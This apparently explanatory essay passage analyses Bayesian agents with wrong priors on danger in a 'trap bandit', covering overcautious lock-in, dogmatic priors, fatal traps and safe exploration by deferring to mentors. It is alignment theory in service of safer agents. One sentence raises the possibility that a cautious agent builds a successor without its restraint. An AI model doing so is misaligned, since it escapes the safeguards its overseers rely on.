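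The trap bandit would behave similarly if catastrophes were not conclusive evidence of danger. Suppose the better-paying arm also yielded −1000 in a safe world, but only once in 10,000 pulls. A catastrophe would then multiply the odds of danger by 100, and the greedy threshold would be about 3%. One catastrophe would usually be enough for an agent with a prior of 0.01. An agent with a prior of one in a million would need at least three, which would take about 300 pulls on average, and it would lose about 2,900. These figures are calculated for a run long enough to include all three catastrophes.

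A prior of exactly zero removes the limit. The agent's model then gives a catastrophe zero probability, so if one happens, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer. If the agent kept its old belief, it would go on losing 9.6 per step for the rest of the run. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice never to assign a probability of zero to anything logically possible.

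The limit also applies to only one run, and only if the agent survives the catastrophe. The agent learns from a catastrophe what type of world it is in, but with a point prior it can't learn that dangerous worlds are more common than it assumed. If it then starts in a new world with the same prior of 0.01, it can expect to lose about as much again.

### Priors that the experiment did not test

Aryal and colleagues ran their Bayesian agents with only two priors, 0.01 and 0.99, so their results show that a very large underestimate can be harmful, but not how large it has to be. For the greedy agent, this can be calculated from the threshold. With almost any prior above 4%, the agent would have avoided the trap arm once it knew which arm that was, just like the agent with the correct prior. An agent that started barely above 4% could still fall below the threshold after a few uneventful trap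 pulls early in the run. An agent that started at 5% would need about 23 such pulls, which would rarely happen.

Thompson sampling has no threshold, so its losses change gradually with the prior. The table gives the calculated expected regret over 100 steps in a dangerous world. In this calculation, the agent already knows the order of the arms, so it avoids the early mistakes described above.

| Prior | Greedy agent | Thompson sampling |
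|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 609 | about 606 |
| 0.05 | 0 | about 597 |
| 0.50 | 0 | about 417 |
| 0.90 | 0 | about 95 |
| 0.99 | 0 | about 10 |

Thompson sampling and the greedy rule perform almost equally at the priors that Aryal and colleagues chose, but very differently at priors in between. At a prior of 0.5, Thompson sampling would still meet a catastrophe in about 43% of dangerous worlds, while the greedy agent would never pull the trap arm. One more experiment at that prior would have revealed the difference.

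The experiment did not include a farsighted agent either. With a prior of 0.01, such an agent would have done about as badly as the greedy agent. With a prior of 0.05, which is below its threshold of about 6% for a 100-step run, it would have done much worse, because it would have tried the trap arm for information and lost about 609 in a dangerous world.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the size of the error in a bandit without catastrophes. The algorithm started with data from an earlier problem, which could be misleading. The best arm had a true average reward of 0.6 and the next best 0.5. The algorithm added an allowance of 0.05 to the earlier estimate for the best arm. When that estimate was 0.49, the total was 0.54, so the best arm still ranked first and regret grew logarithmically, or more and more slowly. When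 the estimate was 0.40, the total was 0.45, so the best arm ranked second. The algorithm then pulled the inferior arm on almost every round, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

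## Too much probability on danger

An agent that overestimates danger avoids an action that would have been safe. In the trap bandit, it pulls the lower-reward arm instead, and that arm gives no evidence about danger. If a greedy agent enters a safe world with a prior of 0.99 on danger, its probability of danger is still about 99% after a million steps.

The agent learns a little at the start, while working out which arm pays less. By calculation, its few mistaken pulls of the better-paying arm lower its probability of danger only from 99% to 98.97%. It would need 774 uneventful pulls to bring that probability below the 4% threshold.

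The prior does not have to be extreme for this to happen. A greedy agent with a prior of 5% rarely makes enough early mistakes to cross the threshold, so it usually avoids the higher-reward arm for the rest of the run, just like the agent that started at 99%.

Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent is a reasonable stand-in for a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.99 on danger in mostly safe worlds, which they did not test, because it got the same results as the greedy agent with that prior when most worlds were dangerous. When only 1% of worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret over 100 steps was 39.6, which corresponds to 99 pulls of the wrong arm at 0.4 each. A greedy agent with the correct prior of 0.01 had a median regret of 0.4.

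### A small loss that never stops

An overcautious agent loses only 0.4 per step, while an overconfident agent loses 9.6 on each pull of the trap arm. But the overconfident agent stops pulling that arm after its first catastrophe, which limits its expected loss to 960. The overcautious agent keeps avoiding the risky arm, so its loss reaches 960 after 2,400 steps and 40,000 after 100,000 steps. In any run longer than 2,400 steps, a greedy agent therefore loses more by wrongly avoiding the risky arm in a safe world than by wrongly trying it in a dangerous one.

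A farsighted agent can escape, because its threshold rises with the length of the run. By calculation, it tries the risky arm from the start when

length of the run > 2,400 × prior odds of danger

With a prior of 0.99 on danger, the odds are 99 to 1, and the agent tries the arm only if the run is longer than 237,600 steps. If the run is slightly shorter, the agent never tries the arm and loses about 95,000 in a safe world. A farsighted agent can lose at most 960 times its prior odds this way, so a larger overestimate of danger can do more damage, unlike a larger underestimate.

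### Slow recovery with Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling recovers from an overestimate, because it sometimes draws a safe world from its posterior and pulls the arm with the higher reward. With a prior of 0.99 on danger, this happens only about once in 100 steps, and each uneventful pull is weak evidence of safety. The table gives calculated averages for a safe world, assuming the agent already knows the order of the arms.

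| Probability of danger | Uneventful pulls needed | Average steps needed | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 70 | 5,070 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 239 | 9,240 | 3,600 |
| 50% | 458 | 10,260 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 676 | 10,570 | 3,956 |
| 1% | 915 | 10,810 | 3,960 |

The agent takes about as long to lower its probability of danger from 99% to 98% as it then takes to get from 98% to 50%. While it is almost certain of danger, it rarely tries the arm, so it gets very little evidence. As its probability of danger falls, it tries the arm more often and learns faster.

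The limit on the total loss is g/h times the prior odds of danger, where g is the extra reward per pull and h is the hazard rate. For the trap bandit this is 40 times the odds, or 3,960 with a prior of 0.99 and about 40,000 with a prior of 0.999. In a run of 100 steps, however, the agent with a prior of 0.99 pulls the better-paying arm only about once and loses 39.6, almost as much as the greedy agent loses.

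The occasional pulls that make this recovery possible do harm if the prior was right. In a dangerous world, they lead to a catastrophe in more than nine out of ten runs of 10,000 steps. If 99% of worlds really are dangerous, Thompson sampling loses more than 900 per run on average, compared with about 40 for a greedy agent that never tries the risky arm.

### Foxes that give up on rabbits

In the trap bandit, a safe world never produces a catastrophe, so an agent can be too cautious there only because of its prior. When safe worlds can also produce bad outcomes, bad luck can make an agent too cautious as well. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) study this case in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*. They wanted to explain why a minority of people suffer from excessive anxiety even though natural selection should favour good responses to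 danger.

In the model, a fox comes across burrows one at a time and decides whether to dig. It gains 1 if it digs and finds a rabbit, loses 1 if it digs and finds a badger, and gets 0 if it walks away. In a good environment, a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, so digging gains 0.5 on average. In a bad environment, three quarters contain badgers, so digging loses 0.5 on average. The two kinds of environment are equally common, so the fox's starting prior of 0.5 is correct. Badgers do not kill the fox, but it has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at each step, which gives it an average life of 20 steps.

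The fox is a farsighted agent. Its best rule follows from the value of each belief, meaning the reward that a fox with that belief can expect over the rest of its life:

value = the larger of 0 and (expected reward from digging + 0.95 × expected value of the belief after digging)

The 0 is the value of walking away. A fox that walks away learns nothing, so it reaches the next burrow with the same belief and walks away again. The factor 0.95 is the chance of surviving to the next step. Meacham and Bergstrom solved the problem with dynamic programming, which computes these values recursively. They found a single cutoff, and the fox stops digging for good once its probability that the environment is bad rises above it.

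Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. The fox's belief therefore depends only on how many more badgers than rabbits it has found. The calculated cutoff for giving up is a belief of about 88%. After finding one more badger than rabbits, the fox's belief is 75%, and it digs again although it expects to lose 0.25 on the next burrow. After finding two more, its belief is 90%, and it gives up.

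After 20 opportunities to dig, 11.1% of the foxes in good environments wrongly believed that theirs was probably bad. Only 0.2% of those in bad environments made the opposite mistake. Meacham and Bergstrom report that the general pattern holds when the parameters change.

The 11.1% can be derived by hand. Let x be the chance that a fox that keeps digging in a good environment ever finds one more badger than rabbits. It may find a badger in the first burrow, with probability 1/4. Otherwise it finds a rabbit and has to make up two badgers instead of one, which has probability x². This gives

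x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²

The relevant solution is x = 1/3, so a surplus of two has probability (1/3)², or 11.1%. More than half of the foxes that give up do so after finding badgers in their first two burrows, which happens to one fox in 16.

Foxes that have been lucky so far in bad environments keep digging, so they keep getting evidence. If they live long enough, they eventually find too many badgers, and their share falls towards zero. The share of overcautious foxes in good environments cannot fall, because these foxes have stopped collecting evidence.

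### Whether more optimism would help

Although the best rule leaves one fox in nine too pessimistic, Meacham and Bergstrom say that any more optimistic rule would lower the average reward. Calculations for stopping at different surpluses of badgers confirm this. The second column of the table gives a starting belief that would lead a fox to stop at each surplus if it used the same 88% cutoff. The last column is for the case where half of the environments are good.

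| Surplus of badgers at which the fox stops | Starting belief that the environment is bad | Share that wrongly stop in a good environment | Lifetime reward, good environment | Lifetime reward, bad environment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never digs) | 0.90 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 33% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
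| 4 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 9.92 | −3.19 | 3.36 |

A fox that waited for a surplus of three badgers would be only a third as likely to give up wrongly, but its average reward would fall from 3.67 to 3.61, because most foxes that give up are right to do so. Every fox in a bad environment eventually reaches a surplus of two, compared with one in nine in a good environment. So of every ten that stop, nine are in bad environments, which matches their 90% belief that the environment is bad. If all ten continued until they reached a surplus of three, the fox in the good environment would gain 6.97 on average, while the other nine would lose 0.91 each, or about 8.2 in total.

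This reply depends on the prior being correct. Suppose three quarters of environments are good, but the foxes still start with a probability of 0.5 that theirs is good. Foxes that stop at a surplus of two then earn 6.38 on average, while those that stop at three earn 6.67, so more optimism would help. A fox that has given up cannot learn this from its own experience.

In the table, the share of foxes in good environments that end up wrongly avoiding burrows rises from about 1% at a starting belief of 0.1 to a third at 0.75. At 0.9 all of them do, because they never dig. The more a fox overestimates the danger at the start, the fewer bad outcomes it takes to make it stop digging, which ends its learning.

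### Evidence that arrives without taking the risk

In Meacham and Bergstrom's second model, the fox can listen for a warning sign at a burrow before deciding, because badgers are usually louder than rabbits. Each animal's loudness varies around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rabbits average 0 in both environments, while badgers average 2 in a good environment and 1 in a bad one, so badgers are easier to recognise in a good environment. Badgers occupy 20% of burrows in both, and the loss from meeting one is now 19. The other settings are unchanged.

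Under the best rule, the fox always digs when the sound's loudness is below 0.11 and never digs when it is above 0.81. In between, it digs only if it is confident enough that the environment is good.

After 20 steps, 8.8% of foxes in good environments wrongly believed that their environment was probably bad, and 4.5% of those in bad environments made the opposite mistake. The first error was about twice as common as the second in this model with sounds, compared with about 55 times as common in the model without them. The two models also differ in their payoffs and in what makes an environment bad, so the sounds may not account for the whole change.

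The sounds weaken the lock-in because a fox hears them even when it walks away. Loud badgers are more common in good environments, so a fox that only listens still gets some evidence and cannot remain wrong forever. But this evidence is weaker than what the fox would get by digging. An unlucky fox that has met badgers after moderate sounds will stop digging when it hears such sounds, so it doesn't find out how often they come from rabbits. A fox can also become too cautious without meeting a badger, if it happens to hear a misleading series of sounds.

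The same remedy would work in the trap bandit. Suppose the world is safe, and an agent with a prior of 0.99 on danger could watch someone else pull the arm with the higher reward once per step. By calculation, its belief in danger would fall below the 4% threshold after about 774 steps. It would have lost about 310 in reward by then, and would lose nothing more.

Meacham and Bergstrom connect their model with exposure therapy, in which patients with anxiety disorders face safe situations that they fear. In the model, a fox forced to dig after moderate sounds would discover its mistake. Meacham and Bergstrom acknowledge that the model leaves out important features of anxiety, such as how nervousness about an exam can itself cause a poor result.

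### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists had already found that a rational agent may stop learning too early. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treated a seller choosing a price as a gambler choosing an arm. The seller does not know how demand depends on price and learns only from sales at the prices it tries. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports that Rothschild showed that even a seller following the best possible policy may never learn the true demand. Later work extended this finding from a fixed list of prices to more general choices.

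Harrison and colleagues study a seller with two theories of demand, one of which is true. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first theory and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both theories give a chance of 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale or a refusal at that price is no evidence for either. If a greedy seller assigns probability 2/3 to the second theory, it will charge exactly 1, and its belief and price will never change. The best price is about 0.78 if the first theory is true and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller permanently loses 8% of the revenue it could have earned in the first case and 6% in the second.

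Although this seller is undecided and the overcautious agent in the trap bandit is almost certain, both stop learning because the action that looks best produces the same results whichever theory is true. Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of the greedy rule limit the total expected loss to a constant, however many customers arrive. These rules keep the seller away from prices that give no information, which sacrifices little when a slightly different price brings in almost as much revenue. In the trap bandit, however, the smallest possible test is a full pull of the risky arm, which an agent with a prior of 0.99 expects to lose 9.5.

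Planning ahead does not necessarily prevent the problem. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that considers the value of information can still converge on an uninformative action if it gives little weight to the future. They call the belief at which this happens a "learning trap", although the agent remains free to choose any action. They note that a nearly uninformative action is generally not the best policy for an agent that cares almost as much about the future as about the present. Similarly, in the trap bandit, even a very pessimistic farsighted agent tries the risky arm if the run is long enough.

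### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that repeating what has worked can bias people and organisations against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk itself. They rarely retry an option that at first looks worse than it is, so the bad impression lasts.

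Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, because a few bad results then have less influence. Denrell and March point out that it also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor. A more optimistic fox has the same problem in a bad environment.

Even partial avoidance can produce this bias. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average, because ten more results dilute early good luck much more than one more result dilutes early bad luck.

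Denrell also shows that Bayesian learners avoid this bias on average, because they account for how much evidence they have. But most of them still end up with an estimate below their prior mean if payoffs and priors are normally distributed and a better first impression leads to more sampling. Most surviving foxes in the fox model also end up pessimistic. In the long run, 5/9 of them stop with a 90% belief that their environment is bad, and the rest become almost certain that it is good. The average belief that the environment is bad is still 50%, which equals the true share of bad environments.

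Studies of people fit this account. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, describes a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. This does not establish that they were too cautious, because they may have learned something true about debt from a bankruptcy. The summary also cites research on trust in which people who wrongly believe that others are untrustworthy avoid dealing with them and so never see evidence against that belief. Friends and employers can break the pattern by leading people into activities they would otherwise avoid.

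### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) study an extreme case of this problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward using a prior over every environment that a computer program could describe. This prior includes the true environment if that environment is computable, but they prove that a particular choice of prior weights can still make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, even a bad one.

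Their construction starts with an ordinary prior of this kind and any computable policy, such as always pulling the same arm. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from it even once, this environment pays 0 forever, which they call "hell". The resulting dogmatic prior gives the two parts weights in the ratio

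hell environment : ordinary prior = 1 : ε

Here ε is a small positive number, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has about 99% of the weight.

As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the agent's belief in hell never changes. Departing from the policy is worth nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

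ε/(1 + ε)

The agent expects to earn less than ε on average if it departs from the policy, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. It may depart only when it expects the policy to earn ε or less.

In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm with an expected reward above zero. Leike and Hutter also describe a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although random guessing would get half right.

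The agent may predict its own experience very well throughout. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not those of actions it never takes. Accurate predictions are therefore no sign that such an agent is right about the dangers it avoids. The same is true of the greedy agent in the trap bandit, which correctly predicts that the lower-paying arm will pay 1 about 30% of the time.

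The result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, not only AIXI, if the prior can have arbitrary weights. An important exception is a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Leike and Hutter chose their priors to produce bad behavior and regard them as unnatural, so the theorem does not show how often a reasonable prior would have this effect. But a less contrived prior can have it too. In the trap bandit, a 5% probability of danger is enough to make a greedy agent give up the better arm.

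One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a modified Bayesian agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whatever its prior. To do this, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. The guarantee is also relative only to the best performance still possible from the agent's current position, so it can hold even after an experiment has left the agent permanently stuck with very low rewards.

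## Dangers that end the agent's learning

In the trap bandit, an agent survives a catastrophe and can use what it learned for the rest of the run. If the catastrophe instead ends the run, the agent loses all its later reward rather than a fixed 1000. The other payouts and the 1% hazard rate stay the same.

This change removes the only evidence that could correct an underestimate of the danger. Once the agent knows the order of the arms, only a catastrophe can raise the probability it assigns to danger, and after a catastrophe it makes no more decisions.

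### Why a longer future can argue for caution

With a discount factor of γ, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, so a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. Discount factors of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to runs that last 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps on average.

An agent that always pulls the lower-paying arm can expect 0.3/(1 − γ). Always pulling the risky arm is worth 0.7/(1 − γ) in a safe world. In a dangerous world, the agent survives each pull with probability 0.99, so the risky arm is worth only 0.7/(1 − 0.99γ). The two arms are equally good when the probability of danger is

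threshold = (1 − b/a) × (1 + (1 − γ)/(γh))

Here a and b are the expected rewards per pull of the risky arm (0.7) and the other arm (0.3), and h is the hazard rate. A farsighted agent that starts pulling the risky arm never has a reason to switch, because each pull it survives lowers the probability it assigns to danger.

The table compares calculated thresholds for three kinds of catastrophe. The second column is the survivable case, whose threshold formula appeared earlier.

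| Discount factor | Costs 1000, agent survives | Ends the run | Costs 1000 and ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | none, always try | 7% |
| 0.999 | 31% | 63% | 26% |
| 0.9999 | 81% | 58% | 50% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, even an agent certain that the risky arm is dangerous values it at about 35, compared with 30 for the other arm. The hazard takes 100 pulls on average to end the run, and the agent has little to lose in such a short future. Avoiding the risky arm is worthwhile for this agent only when the average run is longer than about 134 steps.

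In a very long run, an agent that pulls the risky arm in a dangerous world dies early and gives up nearly 0.3 per step for the rest of the run. In a safe world, it gains 0.4 per step. Both totals grow in proportion to the length of the run, so the threshold approaches 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. When the danger is survivable, the expected loss is at most 960 while the gain keeps growing, so the threshold approaches 100%.

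The last column also rises, because a fixed loss of 1000 matters less in a longer run, but it approaches the same upper limit of 57%. If an arm is more likely than that to be deadly, testing it is not worthwhile, however long the run.

The hazard rate does not affect this limit, because even a small hazard eventually kills an agent that keeps taking the risk. The limit depends on how much more the risky arm yields. If the lower-reward arm yielded 0.69 per step instead of 0.3, the limit would be only 1.4%.

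A wrong prior can lead to much larger losses when a catastrophe ends the agent's learning. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a farsighted agent with a prior of 0.01 loses about 2,930 in a dangerous world, compared with about 950 if it could survive the catastrophe. With a future ten times as long, the first loss rises to about 29,900, while the second stays below 960.

A greedy agent does badly here whatever its prior. The next pull of the risky arm has an expected reward of 0.7 in both types of world, so the agent keeps pulling it even when it is certain of danger.

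### What survivors believe

Suppose that half of all worlds are dangerous, but 1,000 agents each start with a prior of 0.01 and pull the risky arm 100 times. On average, about 317 of the 500 agents in dangerous worlds die. That leaves 183 survivors in dangerous worlds and 500 in safe ones, so about 27% of the survivors are in dangerous worlds. Yet each survivor puts its own probability of danger at about 0.4%, which would be right if only two or three of the 683 were in dangerous worlds.

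Agents with the correct prior of 0.5 would correctly put the probability at 27%. The survivors' odds of danger are 99 times too low, as they were at the start.

After 300 pulls, only about 5% of the survivors are in dangerous worlds, and each survivor puts the probability that its own world is dangerous at about 0.05%. The survivors have become safer as a group because most of the agents in dangerous worlds have died, and no survivor has discovered that its prior was wrong.

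An outside observer who counted the deaths would easily discover that the agents' prior is wrong. The prior implies about six deaths among 1,000 agents in the first 100 pulls, but the observer would count 317. The agents' designer could use this record to give the next agents a better prior.

### The price of guaranteed learning

An agent might try to avoid depending on its prior by testing every action often enough to learn the truth in any world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent is, with probability 1, eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Their proof concerns asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose expected future reward in every computable environment approaches the best still possible from their current position.

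The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that reached heaven could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues say that the theorem's conclusion also holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far. One of them uses Thompson sampling, and another is BayesExp, which explores more than its own beliefs recommend.

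The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gives up on some plan after a thousand attempts. There is a computable environment that has behaved like the true one so far but would give maximal reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt isn't optimal in that environment, so it doesn't meet the definition. But if one of these plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving every attempt is zero. At the trap bandit's hazard rate, the chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is about 1 in 23,000.

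The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing much of its power to act. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had that ability.

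The result is striking because asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement that even an agent stuck in a trap meets. But we can't tell from the theorem when the destruction will happen, so an agent that explores very rarely might last a long time.

A Bayesian agent can avoid this because it has no such guarantee. It stops exploring when its beliefs imply that another test would lower its expected total reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always take a reward of 0.5. Its other action gives a reward of 0 at first, but may switch to giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent's prior gives a probability of one half that the switch will never happen, and its discount factor is 0.9.

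On the first step, trying the other action once is worth 0.5875 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again and won't find out if it starts giving a reward of 1 at step 101.

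Where a Bayesian agent stops depends on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that this is also true of AIXI, whose prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A dogmatic prior can even keep AIXI away from harmless actions. In the fatal trap bandit with a discount factor of 0.9999, an agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly never pulls the risky arm if its prior is 0.6, but pulls it until it dies if its prior is 0.01.

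### Traps and learnability

A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer get as much reward as it could have before. Death is the clearest example. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to show why the usual guarantees fail when there are traps. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will fail in at least one of them, whatever rule it uses.

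Researchers call a set of environments learnable if some agent's average regret per step approaches zero in all of them as its future gets longer. The survivable trap bandit is learnable because an agent that tries the risky arm until the first catastrophe loses at most 960 in total, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long run. The fatal version is not learnable, since if half of all worlds are dangerous, even the best policy has a calculated average regret of about 0.15 per step, however long the future. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou and Honda (2022) prove a similar result for bandits in which ruin ends the run, showing that no policy can keep its regret growing more slowly than the length of the run. They look instead for policies that cannot be improved in one problem without doing worse in another.

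Learnability determines whether a long future can make up for a wrong prior. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online essay, proves that if any agent can learn a set of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent can learn it too. The agent's prior must give every environment a nonzero probability, but the probabilities need not be accurate. This guarantee usually doesn't apply when the environments contain traps, though an agent can sometimes learn where the traps are from harmless actions.

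Whether a prior contains traps also depends on how it divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these chances are part of the environment, like the roll of a die, A is the best choice. An agent that chooses A has no regret, even if it lands in hell, because an agent that knew the environment would also have chosen A.

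The same uncertainty can also be divided into worlds in which each action's destination is already fixed. If the two destinations are independent, A leads to hell and B to heaven in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of these worlds. In that 15%, an agent that takes A has regret, because it has fallen into a trap that an informed agent would have avoided. The agent's best choice is still A and its chance of ending in hell is still 30%, since only the informed agent used for comparison has changed.

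A Bayes-optimal agent needs only the combined probabilities, so its best policy is well defined even when regret cannot approach zero, but that policy can be very hard to compute. According to *computational complexity of rl with traps*, reasonably fast methods can come close to the best policy over a long future when there are no traps and few possible environments. With traps, even this approximation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

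### Delegating to an advisor

If an agent's own experience cannot safely teach it about a danger, the knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent hand over a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm works as follows:

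1. The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and adopts the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates the decision. Otherwise it acts for itself.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happened, including what the advisor did.
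4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a set limit. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that count as safe until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every situation it takes the best action with at least a small probability ε. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor. For example, in a bandit without traps, an advisor that chooses arms at random would be good enough.

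Under these assumptions, Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per step and the share of decisions it delegates both approach zero as its future gets longer. If the future becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to the discount factor in advance.

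In the fatal trap bandit, an advisor can correct a wrong prior. Suppose the advisor pulls the risky arm 10% of the time in safe worlds and never in dangerous ones. The agent starts with a 1% prior on danger and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below 0.5%. Whenever it wants to pull the risky arm, it delegates the choice to the advisor. In a safe world, the advisor pulls that arm after about ten delegations on average, which proves that the world is safe. In a dangerous world, each delegation without such a pull divides the odds of safety by about 1.1. The agent considers safety and danger about equally likely after 44 delegations and rules out a safe world after 94, without risking its life.

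If the limit for discarding hypotheses were 5%, the agent would discard the dangerous world after the first step and then pull the risky arm freely. Kosoy's theorem avoids this by assuming equal starting probabilities for all hypotheses and a limit below that starting value. The agent still has a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis by bad luck.

The assumption about the advisor matters even more. An advisor with the same wrong prior as the agent would pull the risky arm in a dangerous world. The agent would take this as proof of safety and lower its probability of danger to zero.

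### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of Mentee handing over control approaches zero. Unlike Kosoy's result, this holds in any computable environment.

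Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself by acting on a wrong belief when it pursues reward instead of exploring. In the fatal trap bandit, a Mentee that gave danger a prior probability of 0.01 would pull the risky arm whenever it wasn't deferring to the mentor, unless the mentor's behavior had already changed its beliefs enough to prevent this.

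*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness by making the agent plan for the worst case over a set of world models. Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by deliberately making the prior too pessimistic. True rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. Once the agent has come to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, which become less frequent.

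They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause any given event that a short computer program can recognise. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. The expected number of times the agent defers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. Making w 100 times smaller raises ln(1/w) by only 4.6, so a poor prior adds a limited number of requests for help. The agent pays for its caution by avoiding good surprises as well as bad ones. It is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

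Another approach uses no prior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that without further assumptions, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike those in which the mentor has already advised it. Its average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

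This can take a very long time when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on requests over T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 requests in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10.

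## General bounds on the cost of a wrong prior

The losses calculated so far depend on the payouts, the hazard rate and the kind of catastrophe. A designer who doesn't know these details can still bound the loss from a wrong prior with general theorems, which require little more than the prior and the length of the run. Most of these theorems concern Thompson sampling, whose choices change gradually as its beliefs change.

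### The probability given to the true world

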